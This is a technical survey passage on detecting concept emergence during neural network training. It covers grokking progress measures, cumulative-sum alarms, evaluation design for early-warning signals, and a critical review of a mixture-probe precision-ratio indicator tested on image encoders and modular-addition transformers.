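Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example of a signal that changes long before a network's behaviour does, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, each a single training step on all the training pairs.

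They then worked out how the finished network does the addition. For a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it:

1. turns each input into a position on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the number a;
2. combines the two positions using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb);
3. gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum;
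4. adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

One frequency does not separate the candidate answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the correct answer. The main network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Each frequency uses two directions in the activations of the network's 512 neurons, one for the cosine of the sum and one for the sine. Nanda and colleagues halved the loss by keeping only these ten directions. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

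They turned this into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output scores keep only a constant and the terms for the sum at the key frequencies. It measures how well the general solution works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few would hardly affect them. If excluded loss rises, the network is relying more on the general solution.

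| Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. Someone who knew which frequencies to remove could have calculated it at epoch 2,000 from the network's outputs at that epoch. But Nanda and colleagues identified those frequencies from the finished network, and the frequencies differ from run to run. A second run with a different random seed used k = 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which appear in the main run's list.

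In a footnote, they suggest avoiding this problem by calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest value, which gives broadly similar curves. A researcher could use this version live on a new run, with a threshold set on earlier runs, but would still need to know that the network solves the task with frequencies. Nanda and colleagues learned this by analyzing a trained network.

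That knowledge transfers poorly to other tasks, even to modular subtraction. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies how networks learn other group operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Keeping only the key frequencies improved the loss for addition, but *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that it made the loss significantly worse for subtraction, where the network also depends on other frequencies.

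The measures also do not show when the jump will come. All five runs with the main settings had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues report that the measures improve before the jump, but that there is no general way to predict its timing. Bau Lab's course page overstates this result when it credits them with being able to predict exactly when grokking would occur.

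### Dates that come from the threshold

Choosing a threshold in advance prevents hindsight, but the detection date still depends on the metric the threshold is applied to. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how a smooth improvement can look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, its accuracy is about p^L. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of getting all ten tokens of a ten-token answer right rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

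Suppose p rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 over 15,000 steps, and a researcher says that the ability has emerged once half the answers are fully correct. For the same network, the ability emerges at about step 7,100 with five-token answers and about step 13,300 with ten-token answers, but does not emerge within the 15,000 steps with twenty-token answers.

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, though the formula reproduced the general shape of the published results. They studied models of different sizes rather than following one model through training, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

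Small test sets can hide early progress too. A model with a true accuracy of 1% has a 61% chance of getting every question wrong on a 50-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for two arithmetic tasks, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance.

Some jumps remain even when measured with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, scoring both whether each model chose the right answer and the probability it gave that answer. Both scores began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, which are hard to explain by the choice of any one metric. A live alarm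 should therefore monitor a continuous quantity where possible, so that any jump is more likely to come from the network than from the metric.

### Adding up weak evidence

Even a continuous measure is noisy, because each reading uses a limited sample of inputs. The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading passes a limit, but it misses a run of readings that are each only slightly high. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm can detect such a run because it adds up the small excesses.

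Suppose a measure normally has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its mean rises to 1 when a concept forms. The alarm keeps a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 0.5)

The detector goes off when the running total S passes 5. Before the change, each reading x_t lowers S by 0.5 on average, and the reset keeps S from falling below zero. After the change, each reading raises S by 0.5 on average, so S takes about ten readings to reach 5.

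The number 0.5 is half the rise the alarm is meant to detect. It comes from the ratio of a reading's likelihood under the raised mean to its likelihood under the original mean. For a variance of 1, the logarithm of that ratio is exactly x − 0.5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, cites a proof that, for independent readings, no other alarm with the same rate of false alarms detects this rise faster.

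A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through a case in which the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth reading. No single reading goes beyond three standard deviations, so the simple alarm never goes off. The running total goes 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and 5.9, and passes 5 on the fifth reading after the change. The chapter also compares the average number of readings before each alarm goes off, with both alarms set to detect falls as well as rises:

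| Change in the mean, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Single reading beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. A version that detects only rises would give a false alarm about once every 930 readings.

A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. This is a good trade because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. In this example, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 4.6 readings.

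These delays are counted in readings, so their length in training steps depends on how often the researcher measures. If excluded loss had behaved like this example and Nanda and colleagues had measured it every 100 epochs, an alarm that took ten readings would have gone off about 1,000 epochs after the rise began, leaving about 7,000 epochs of lead time. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so ten readings would take 10,000 steps.

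### Correlated readings, drift and many signals

Real training runs violate the assumptions behind these numbers because each step changes the weights only slightly, so a reading that is high by chance is often followed by another high one. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings shortens the average time to a false alarm from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and feed the prediction errors into the alarm.

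Drift is harder to handle because the size of the activations, the length of the weight vector and the largest eigenvalue can all change throughout training, whether or not a concept is forming. Suppose the normal mean rises by 0.001 per reading. After 500 readings it passes 0.5 and the running total starts to climb. Even with no noise, the alarm would go off at about reading 600. A scheduled change in the learning rate could set it off sooner.

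Xie and colleagues describe a version of the cumulative sum that compares how likely each reading is with and without the change, given all the previous readings. It can handle correlation and drift, but it needs a model of how the readings behave when no concept emerges. Researchers could estimate that model from earlier runs, as long as the new run drifts in the same way. They could also subtract the average of recent readings from each new one, but this would partly cancel the signal from a concept that forms gradually.

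Monitoring more signals produces more false alarms. A researcher who attaches the example alarm to each of 1,000 independent dictionary features should expect about one false alarm per reading. To reduce this to one per 1,000 readings across all the features, they would have to raise the limit from 5 to about 12, according to an approximation that Bourazas gives. The average delay would then grow from 10 readings to 24.

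### Scoring an alarm

To score an alarm, a researcher needs a separate definition of the event it should signal, such as test accuracy passing 90%. They can use labels and the whole training run to determine when that event happened, because only the alarm has to work without hindsight. But they have to choose the event in advance. In Pythia, so many features begin to form around step 1,000 that almost any alarm shortly before then would precede the formation of some feature.

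A fair test should report:

- the lead time in every run, including negative values where the alarm came after the event;
- the number of false alarms, with a stated limit on how long after an alarm the event may come;
- the number of events that the alarm missed;
- what the alarm did in runs where nothing emerged;
- results from several random seeds that played no part in setting the threshold;
- the same results for simple alternatives.

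Lead time means little by itself. Here are two alarms in an invented test of 20 runs, 12 of which grok:

| | Alarm before grokking | Alarm in the 8 runs that never grok | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful alarm | 9 of 12 | 1 of 8 | 3,000 steps |
| An alarm at step 1 of every run | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 9,000 steps |

The useless alarm has the longer lead time and misses nothing. Only the runs without grokking expose it.

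Those runs should be hard to tell apart from the others in advance. Nanda and colleagues found that excluded loss did not rise in a typical run without weight decay, which also never grokked. This is encouraging, but anyone who knew the settings could have predicted that the run would not grok. A harder test would use settings under which only some seeds grok. In the experiments described earlier, for example, three of ten runs grokked at a weight decay of 2. Some of the other seven might have grokked with more training, so the test also needs a fixed end point.

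Testing an alarm on only a few runs leaves its false-alarm rate uncertain. If it raises no alarms in five runs where nothing emerges, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% per run, at 95% confidence. With 20 such runs and no alarms, that upper limit falls to 14%.

The simple alternatives should include an alarm at a fixed step and alarms based on the training loss or the size of the weights. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the sum of squared weights also fell while the general solution was forming, and calculating it requires no knowledge of Fourier transforms. Excluded loss would have to give earlier or more reliable warnings than that sum to justify the extra work. The comparison should use the same false-alarm rate for every alarm, because loosening an alarm's threshold makes it go off earlier.

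## A mixture probe that signals when clusters can separate

Fuming Yang's probe needs no labels and works while the network is still training. It is a small second model that fits clusters to the network's activations. The method compares the width of those clusters with the spread of the activations, and signals when the clusters are narrow enough to move apart. Yang defines concept emergence as this moment.

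### Fitting clusters to the activations

The second model, called a mixture probe, treats each activation z as a random draw from one of K equally likely Gaussian clusters. The clusters differ only in their centres, μ₁ to μ_K. They all have the same variance, 1/β, in every direction, where β is the precision. If β is 0.25, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

The probe learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the centres and β to make the observed activations more probable. The part of its loss that depends on the centres is

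L = −average over z of log Σ_k exp(−β‖z − μ_k‖²/2)

Every activation belongs partly to every cluster. Cluster k's share of it is

p(k|z) = exp(−β‖z − μ_k‖²/2) / Σ_j exp(−β‖z − μ_j‖²/2)

and each activation pulls on a centre in proportion to that share.

The probe works on copies of the activations and sends no gradient back to the network, so the network trains exactly as it would without a probe. When Yang repeated one run with K set to 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the largest variance of the activations took the same values over training each time, to the precision reported.

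### When coinciding centres become unstable

Suppose all K centres sit at the average activation. Every activation is then split equally among the clusters, with weight 1/K each, and the gradient is zero because the activations' pulls on each centre cancel. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, determines whether the centres return after a small push. If the push is along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, the loss rises and gradient descent brings the centres back, whereas a negative eigenvalue means gradient descent carries them further away.

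The block of the Hessian that links centre k to centre l is

H_kl = (β/K)·δ_kl·I − (β²/K)·(δ_kl − 1/K)·S

Here S is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and δ_kl is 1 if k and l are the same centre and 0 otherwise. The term with I holds a centre at the average, because moving away would put it further from the activations overall. The term with S pushes the centre away from the average, because a centre that moves to one side gains a larger share of the activations on that side, and they pull it further.

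The eigenvectors fall into two families:

- **All centres move together.** Their shares do not change, so the term with S cancels. The eigenvalue is β/K, which is always positive.
- **The centres move apart, with displacements that add up to zero.** Along an axis where the activations have variance λ_i, the eigenvalue is (β/K)(1 − βλ_i).

The lowest eigenvalue belongs to centres moving apart along the axis with the largest variance, λ_max. It reaches zero at the critical precision,

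β_c = 1/λ_max

For example, take K = 10 and activations with two coordinates, whose variances are 4 and 1. The critical precision is 0.25. The Hessian has 20 eigenvalues but only three distinct values, which change with β as follows:

| β | Together (2 modes) | Apart, along the axis with variance 4 (9 modes) | Apart, along the axis with variance 1 (9 modes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.020 | +0.004 | +0.016 |
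| 0.25 | +0.025 | 0 | +0.019 |
| 0.30 | +0.030 | −0.006 | +0.021 |

K scales all the eigenvalues but does not move the threshold. The threshold is where each cluster is as wide as the activations along their longest axis, which is a standard deviation of 2. At β = 0.20, each cluster has a standard deviation of 2.24, so one cluster is wide enough to cover the activations. At β = 0.30, the standard deviation of each cluster is 1.83, and the centres can fit the activations better by spreading out.

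### The same threshold in earlier work

Yang credits the threshold to Kenneth Rose, Eitan Gurewitz and Geoffrey Fox, who derived it in 1990 for deterministic annealing, a method for clustering a fixed dataset. The method starts at a high "temperature" T, where every point belongs almost equally to every cluster. As T is gradually lowered, clusters split one after another. A cluster splits when T falls to 2λ_max, and its centres separate along the axis with the most variance. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) gives a full derivation.

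The 2 comes from a difference in notation. Rose weights a point by exp(−‖z − μ‖²/T), while Yang uses exp(−β‖z − μ‖²/2), so β equals 2/T. In the example above, T_c is 8, so β_c is 2/8, or 0.25. Assuming β = 1/T would give 0.125, and the probe would signal a split at half the correct precision. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim, 2020) uses the variance of the clusters instead, which avoids the conversion. The first split comes when that variance equals λ_max, which is the same condition.

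Bayati, Salapaka and Talebi (2026), in *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?*, state the result for any distribution with finite variance and for two or more centres. This generality limits what a crossing can show, because the covariance matrix is the only property of the data that affects the threshold.

Yang's contribution is to apply the threshold to a network that is still learning. In deterministic annealing, the data stay fixed and the researcher lowers the temperature, whereas Yang's probe learns β, and β_c changes as training changes the activations. The indicator is the precision ratio β/β_c, usually reported as its natural logarithm, which is zero at the threshold.

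### How the centres move apart

The Hessian shows when coinciding centres become unstable but not where they go next. Two centres are enough to see this. Put them at distances ε and −ε from the average along the longest axis. For small ε, the loss changes by about

(β/2)(1 − βλ_max)·ε² + (β⁴m₄/12)·ε⁴

where m₄ is the average fourth power of the activations' distance from their mean along that axis. Below β_c, both terms are positive and the loss is lowest at ε = 0. Above it, the ε² term is negative, and the loss has two equal minima, one on each side of zero.

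Yang describes the motion with a standard equation:

dε/dt = (β − β_c)·ε − α·ε³ + noise

Here α is a positive constant. Without noise, ε shrinks to zero when β is below β_c and settles at ±√((β − β_c)/α) when β is above it. A graph of the equilibrium values of ε against β has one branch below β_c and three above it, with the middle one unstable, so mathematicians call the change a pitchfork bifurcation. The separation grows continuously from zero, as in the second-order transitions described earlier.

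The equation omits an ε³ term that the loss can contain when there are more than two centres and the activations have a longer tail on one side. With this term, the centres may jump apart instead of separating smoothly, and may do so slightly before β reaches β_c. Rose leaves out the higher-order terms and notes that a complete proof would have to check them.

The centres can take time to separate visibly after instability begins, because ε grows at a rate of only β − β_c. If β_c is 0.25, ε takes about 460 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.1 with β held at 0.26, and about 46 with β at 0.35. In Yang's tests on artificial data, the centres separated visibly only when β was about 30% above β_c. When Yang lowered β again, they merged within 4% of β_c. This difference makes sense because separation has to grow from tiny random differences, whereas merging starts from a large separation.

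### Why β and β_c should cross

Yang proves that β and β_c must be equal at some point in training, given three assumptions about the long run:

1. β stops falling and stays above some positive number c.
2. β_c stops rising, on average.
3. β_c stays below c.

The proof uses the fact that β − β_c changes continuously. The difference is negative at the start and positive later, so at some moment it is zero.

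The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Assumptions 1 and 3 together imply that β ends up above β_c, and the proof does not use assumption 2. The proof also requires β to start below β_c, which is not a listed assumption. Yang adds it during the proof, on the grounds that the researcher chooses a low starting value. The result does not give the time when β crosses β_c, and β could fall below β_c again later.

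Assumption 2 is a claim about the network, because β_c falls only if the largest variance grows. Yang justifies it by arguing that training spreads the activations out if it preserves information. If the activations collapse towards a single point, β_c grows without limit, and Yang expects no crossing. But a network can shrink all its activations without losing information, and in some of Yang's image networks β_c rose for long stretches of training.

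A simpler reason to expect a crossing is that, while the centres coincide, the best β is above β_c unless the activations spread equally in every direction. With coinciding centres, the best-fitting cluster variance is the average variance of the activations over all axes, as Bonnaire and colleagues' formula without their prior shows. The best β is therefore 1 divided by the average variance, while β_c is 1 divided by the largest.

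In the example with variances of 4 and 1, the average is 2.5 and the best β is 0.4, above the critical value of 0.25. A probe whose β starts below 0.25 will cross that threshold on its way to 0.4 even if the network is frozen.

When such a crossing happens depends on the probe's settings. Yang starts log β at −2.5 and updates it with a learning rate of 0.01, using optimisers from the Adam family. These rescale each update, so a parameter that moves steadily in one direction changes by about 0.01 per step. Log β therefore takes at least 110 steps to reach log 0.25, or −1.39. Starting at −3.5 would add about 100 steps, and a learning rate of 0.001 would make the whole increase take about ten times as long.

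Yang's grokking runs fit this account. For all five values of K, log β rose by 0.88 in the first 100 steps and the crossing came at step 40. K makes no difference this early because coinciding centres act as a single cluster. The timing of a crossing therefore depends on the chosen starting value and learning rate as well as on a property of the network.

### Running the probe during training

The indicator meets the requirements for live detection because it uses only current activations and the probe's own history, and its threshold of zero comes from a derivation rather than from a finished run. A live version would work as follows.

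Before training:

1. Choose a layer, a fixed set of inputs for measuring the covariance, and how often to measure it.
2. Set K = 10 and log β = −2.5. Place the centres at the average activation, with tiny random differences between them.

At every training step:

3. Copy the activations for the current batch and block any gradient from the probe to the network.
4. Calculate each cluster's share of each activation. Update the centres with a learning rate of 0.005 and log β with a rate of 0.01, so as to make the activations more probable.

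At every measurement:

5. Run the fixed inputs through the network, calculate the covariance matrix of their activations and find its largest eigenvalue, λ_max.
6. Record log(β/β_c), which equals log β + log λ_max.
7. If the first recorded value was negative, raise the alarm when a later one is above zero. If the first was already positive, report that the probe cannot detect a crossing.

The random differences in step 2 are necessary because identical centres would receive identical updates and never separate. The fixed set in step 5 has to be large because the largest eigenvalue computed from a small sample is too high. With 768 dimensions and a true variance of 1 along every axis, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3.5 for 1,000 inputs and about 1.26 for 50,000.

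Step 7 matters in practice because a starting value of −2.5 corresponds to β = 0.082, which puts the probe below the threshold only if λ_max is under about 12.2. When Yang attached the probe to the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, log(β/β_c) was already +2.6 at the first step, which implies a λ_max of about 160. The probe could not cross the threshold, so Yang followed the training of a sparse autoencoder on that layer instead.

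A lower starting value would produce a crossing. If log β started at −6 and Pythia's activations stayed fixed, log β would have to rise by 0.9 and would cross after about 90 steps. But the timing of that crossing would only reflect how long the probe takes to raise log β, since Pythia would not have changed.

Yang also ran the probe with K = 1 on a small language model trained from scratch. Before training, log(β/β_c) was between 2 and 3, about the same as with K = 10. One centre has nothing to separate from, so a positive value does not show that the activations form clusters.

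### Crossings without a new concept

Suppose β is 0.1 and the activations have variances of 4 and 1. Then β_c is 0.25 and the precision ratio is 0.4, which is below the threshold. If the network's weights change so that every activation doubles, the variances become 16 and 4, β_c falls to 0.0625, and the ratio rises to 1.6. The probe now signals that clusters can separate, although the angles between activations haven't changed. NC1 hasn't changed either, because the spread within classes and the spread between them have both grown fourfold. If the next layer begins by rescaling its input to a standard size, as layers in many language models do, the network's output may not change either.

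A probe that keeps learning would eventually adapt. The best β also falls to a quarter of its old value, so a settled ratio would return to its previous value. But at 0.01 per step, adapting would take at least 140 steps, and the alarm would go off before then.

The change can be much smaller than a doubling. At β = 0.2, the probe is just below its threshold on the original activations, and stretching them by 12% along the longest axis takes it past the threshold. Bayati and colleagues make the same point about data at the threshold, where even a slight expansion about the mean makes the coinciding centres unstable.

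Activations that form a single cluster also have a critical precision. Yang tested this with one round Gaussian cluster in two dimensions. At the same precision ratio, the centres separated about 27 times less than on data with two clusters, and they split in a different random direction in each run. Yang reasonably concludes that the method needs structure in the data to give an informative split. Because the precision crossed its critical value in both cases, the evidence of structure is in how the centres separate afterwards.

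A round cluster is also an easy case to tell apart. Compare these two sets of activations:

- a single elongated Gaussian cluster with variances of 4 and 1;
- two round clusters with a variance of 1, centred at −1.73 and 1.73 along one axis.

The single cluster and the pair both have variances of 4 and 1 overall. They therefore have the same covariance matrix, the same Hessian and the same β_c of 0.25, and no rule based on the crossing can distinguish them. The distance between the centres after the crossing hardly helps. At β = 0.26, two centres settle about 0.4 from the average for the single cluster and 0.5 for the pair. At very high precision, where each activation belongs entirely to its nearest centre, the distances are 1.60 and 1.77. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether few activations lie between the centres.

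Earlier work on clustering describes the same behaviour. In one of Rose's examples, the points come from six Gaussian clusters of equal width. As the temperature falls, the number of fitted clusters rises from one to six, and then jumps to 19. Once the fitted clusters are narrower than the real ones, the centres start to divide the points within each real cluster. Bonnaire and colleagues saw the same thing when they fitted 25 centres to an artificial dataset with five clusters, and attributed these late splits to random fluctuations within the clusters.

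### Concepts without a crossing

The probe can also miss a concept. In the toy layer of coloured shapes described earlier, the variance is 4.25 along the shape axis and 1.25 along the colour axis. If the network learns shape first, the variance along the colour axis starts at 0.25, which comes from the random scatter of individual items. Learning colour raises that variance fivefold, but λ_max stays at 4.25, so β_c stays at 0.235. A probe that tracks only the first crossing would therefore not detect that the network had learned colour.

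Later splits could reveal that the network has learned colour. After the centres have separated into one group for squares and one for circles, each group has its own covariance matrix and critical precision. This second threshold is 1/0.25 = 4 before the network learns colour and 1/1.25 = 0.8 afterwards, when the centres within each shape can separate by colour once β is above 0.8.

These later thresholds are harder to calculate. *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization* (Rose, 1991) gives an exact value for the first split but only approximate values for the rest. After the first split, each activation still belongs partly to several groups. Bonnaire and colleagues approximate the next threshold by assigning every point to its most likely group and finding the largest eigenvalue within each group. Yang confirmed the second threshold on artificial data with two clear levels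 of clusters, but has not tested it on sparse autoencoder features.

Even the first split may not correspond to a concept. The centres separate along the axis with the most variance, and in Pythia's sixth layer that axis may come from the few extremely large activation values that Delisle and Tan described. Yang defines emergence as the moment when the activations can first be divided into clusters that match classes. But the calculation doesn't use class labels, so a researcher has to use them separately to check whether the clusters match.

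### What belongs to the probe and what to the network

The centres and β are parts of the probe, while λ_max and NC1 describe the network's activations. No gradient passes from the probe to the network, so an instability among the centres cannot make the network reorganise. In Yang's repeated run, the network grokked at step 8,500 whatever the value of K, and it would have done so without the probe.

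In Yang's account of grokking, the coinciding state becomes unstable early and the network then takes thousands of steps to leave it. The account adds a weight decay term to the pitchfork equation, but in that equation's derivation, ε is the distance between the probe's centres. Weight decay acts on the network's weights and can affect the centres only through the activations. For the equation to explain a delay in the network, ε would have to describe the network's own state, and the probe's Hessian does not describe how that state changes. Yang's measurements might still show that a crossing reliably comes before grokking, but this would be an observed pattern rather than a consequence of the theory.

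The ratio may be more informative after the centres have separated. The best-fitting cluster variance is then the average variance inside the clusters, so the ratio becomes

β/β_c ≈ λ_max / (average variance within clusters)

It rises when the clusters become tighter relative to the overall spread. It resembles the reciprocal of NC1, but uses fitted clusters instead of labelled classes. Doubling all the activations changes it only until β adapts.

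The ratio depends on the number of centres, K, even when the activations are identical. In the toy layer with both properties learned, placing two centres on the two shapes gives an average within-cluster variance of 0.75 and a ratio of 5.7. Using four centres, one for each kind of item, reduces the variance to 0.25 and raises the ratio to 17. Yang found the same pattern at step 10,000 of the grokking run, where log(β/β_c) was 3.46 with two centres and 4.62 with 50. Yang therefore advises against comparing values from probes with different K.

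Only β_c comes directly from the network. It is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which a researcher can track without fitting any clusters. A fair test of the indicator should therefore compare it with simple alternatives, including λ_max alone.

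## Tests of the mixture probe on image encoders and grokking

Yang tested the precision ratio on two kinds of network that were still learning: image encoders, which turn pictures into activations, and small transformers that grok.

### The predicted trajectories

Yang plots each run as a path, with log(β/β_c) on the horizontal axis and log NC1 on the vertical one. In the complete version, NC1 rises slowly while the ratio is below its threshold, peaks near the crossing and falls as clusters separate. Yang calls this a full V and expects three other shapes:

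| Shape | When it should occur | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Full V | β starts below β_c, which stays fixed | A sparse autoencoder trained on a frozen language model |
| Fold-back | β_c overtakes β, so the ratio falls while NC1 is still falling | Image encoders |
| Delayed escape | The ratio passes the threshold, but NC1 stays high for a long time | Grokking |
| No arc | Training does not push activations into clusters | Rotation prediction |

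Computing NC1 requires labels, so someone watching only the ratio could not tell whether a network had reorganised yet.

The four shapes also exclude very little. After the crossing, NC1 may fall as the ratio rises, fall as the ratio falls, stay high, or vary independently. Yang writes on the paper's demonstration page that a fifth shape would falsify the model. The grokking runs without weight decay arguably have one, since NC1 rose to about 10⁸ after the crossing and never came down. Yang counts these runs as not having escaped yet.

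### Image encoders

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Yang trained ResNet-18 encoders on them with two methods that do not use the class labels. SimCLR trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of one image and different activations to different images. DINO trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Yang used a third method, rotation prediction, as the negative control.

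| Method | Dataset | Later fall in log(β/β_c) | Correlation with log NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | CIFAR-100 | 3.4 | +0.90 |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | Slightly less | +0.99 |
| DINO | CIFAR-10 | About 0.5 | +0.96 |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | About 0.5 | +0.74 |
| Rotation prediction | CIFAR-10 | No clear pattern | −0.48 |

These runs do not test the crossing on CIFAR-10, because the untrained encoder already had a log ratio of about +3.9. With the probe's usual starting value, this implies a largest variance of about 600, fifty times the limit for starting below the threshold. The proof that β and β_c must cross assumes the probe starts below the threshold, so it does not apply here.

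On CIFAR-100, the log ratio in the DINO run peaked at +7.09 around epoch 35 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and fell to +3.68 by epoch 300. Unless β fell, the largest variance must have shrunk about 30-fold. Yang suggests the encoder was spreading its activations over more axes to accommodate 100 classes. That is plausible, but it means β_c rose for most of the run, whereas the crossing theorem assumes β_c eventually stops rising.

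Yang concludes that data complexity controls the size of the fold. Two datasets are too few to establish this, and the DINO runs also differ in other ways. The CIFAR-10 run lasted only 50 epochs, 15 more than the CIFAR-100 run took to peak. Its precision came from DINO's own temperature setting instead of the mixture probe. The SimCLR runs both lasted 300 epochs and make a better comparison.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other, and successive epochs are not independent observations. The theory also does not predict the sign of the correlation. Yang accepts a negative correlation when the ratio is rising and a positive one when it is falling, so the only remaining prediction is that NC1 falls during training, which often happens anyway.

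The rotation control has a different problem. In the standard version of the task, the network predicts which of four rotations was applied to an image, so training does push activations into clusters. Those clusters correspond to rotations rather than kinds of object, so NC1 measured with object labels would not detect them. The control also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so it almost certainly started above the threshold like the other CIFAR-10 runs. It differed from them in its NC1 curve, which a label-free alarm cannot measure.

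Yang did see a crossing in a simpler case, at about step 360 in a small SimCLR network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The probe's centres then spread into regions that partly matched the digits, with a clustering accuracy of 54.3%. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, also crossed on MNIST, but its clustering accuracy was only about 26%, and two centres captured 80% of the images. Yang concludes that a crossing is necessary but not sufficient for useful clusters. The autoencoder result is good evidence that it is not sufficient.

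Yang also lowered β by hand on a trained CIFAR-10 encoder. With the SimCLR loss switched off, the centres merged close to the predicted point and NC1 rose from about 0.5 to 1.6. A probe that sends no gradient to the encoder cannot change NC1, so the mixture model was presumably training the encoder here. If so, the result shows that a clustering loss can keep activations clustered, which is a different claim from the one about a passive probe.

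### The grokking runs

For the grokking tests, Yang trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113. Most runs trained on 30% of the possible pairs, and each training step used the full training set. The probe used activations at the equals sign, and Yang measured their covariance on the test pairs. Yang counted a network as having grokked once its test accuracy passed 50%. Yang ran each setting with three random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

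| Setting | Training pairs memorised | Crossing | Grokking | Final log(β/β_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 97, weight decay 1.0 | Step 253 | Step 37 | Step 8,900 | 4.49 |
| Modulo 113, weight decay 1.0 | Step 297 | Step 39 | Step 6,633 | 4.88 |
| Modulo 97, weight decay 0.3 | Step 263 | Step 36 | Step 38,150 | 4.07 |
| Modulo 97, weight decay 1.0, half the pairs | Step 242 | Step 54 | Step 1,250 | 4.45 |
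| Modulo 97, no weight decay | Step 273 | Step 36 | Not by step 50,000 | 6.07 |

Yang divides each run into three stages. First the ratio crosses its threshold, then the network stays on a long plateau, and finally it leaves the plateau and generalises. Yang argues that the network becomes able to grok within about 40 steps and spends the rest of the plateau leaving an unstable state.

The crossing usually varies by only about two steps between seeds. But it also occurred in all three runs that never grokked, at the same time as in the others, so it does not help predict whether a run will grok.

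The time of crossing does not predict when a network will grok either. The networks trained on half the pairs crossed last and grokked first, while those with weight decay of 0.3 crossed at almost the same step as those with 1.0 but took four times as long to grok. A higher ratio is not a sign of grokking either, since the runs with the highest final ratios never grokked.

All the crossings came before the network had memorised its training pairs, so they marked something that happens during ordinary fitting. In one run with weight decay of 1.0, β_c was 0.0213 at step 100, so the largest variance was about 47. At the crossing, at step 40, the largest variance must have been between about 8 and 12. The crossing therefore reflected a change in the network as well as the steady rise of β, but a researcher could have seen the same change by plotting the largest variance.

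That variance rose from 38 at step 1,000 to 160 at step 10,000, and this network grokked at step 8,500. The largest variance could be a useful warning sign without any clusters, but only if most of the rise came before grokking. Yang's readings are too far apart to show whether it did.

The ratio β/β_c changed little during the reorganisation. At the escape, NC1 fell from about 5 million to about 250 within a few hundred steps, while log(β/β_c) moved by less than 1. This sharp fall coincided with the jump in test accuracy, so NC1 is a good way to date the change afterwards. But computing NC1 requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure test accuracy directly.

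### Weight decay and the length of the plateau

Yang's strongest result on grokking is that the delay depends heavily on weight decay. Yang ran three seeds at each of six strengths for up to 200,000 steps, and all 18 networks grokked. A power law summarises the results:

steps to grokking ≈ 9,050 × (weight decay)^−1.23

| Weight decay | Observed average | Power law | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 | +3% |
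| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 | −26% |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 | +4% |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 | −6% |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 | −16% |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 | +2% |

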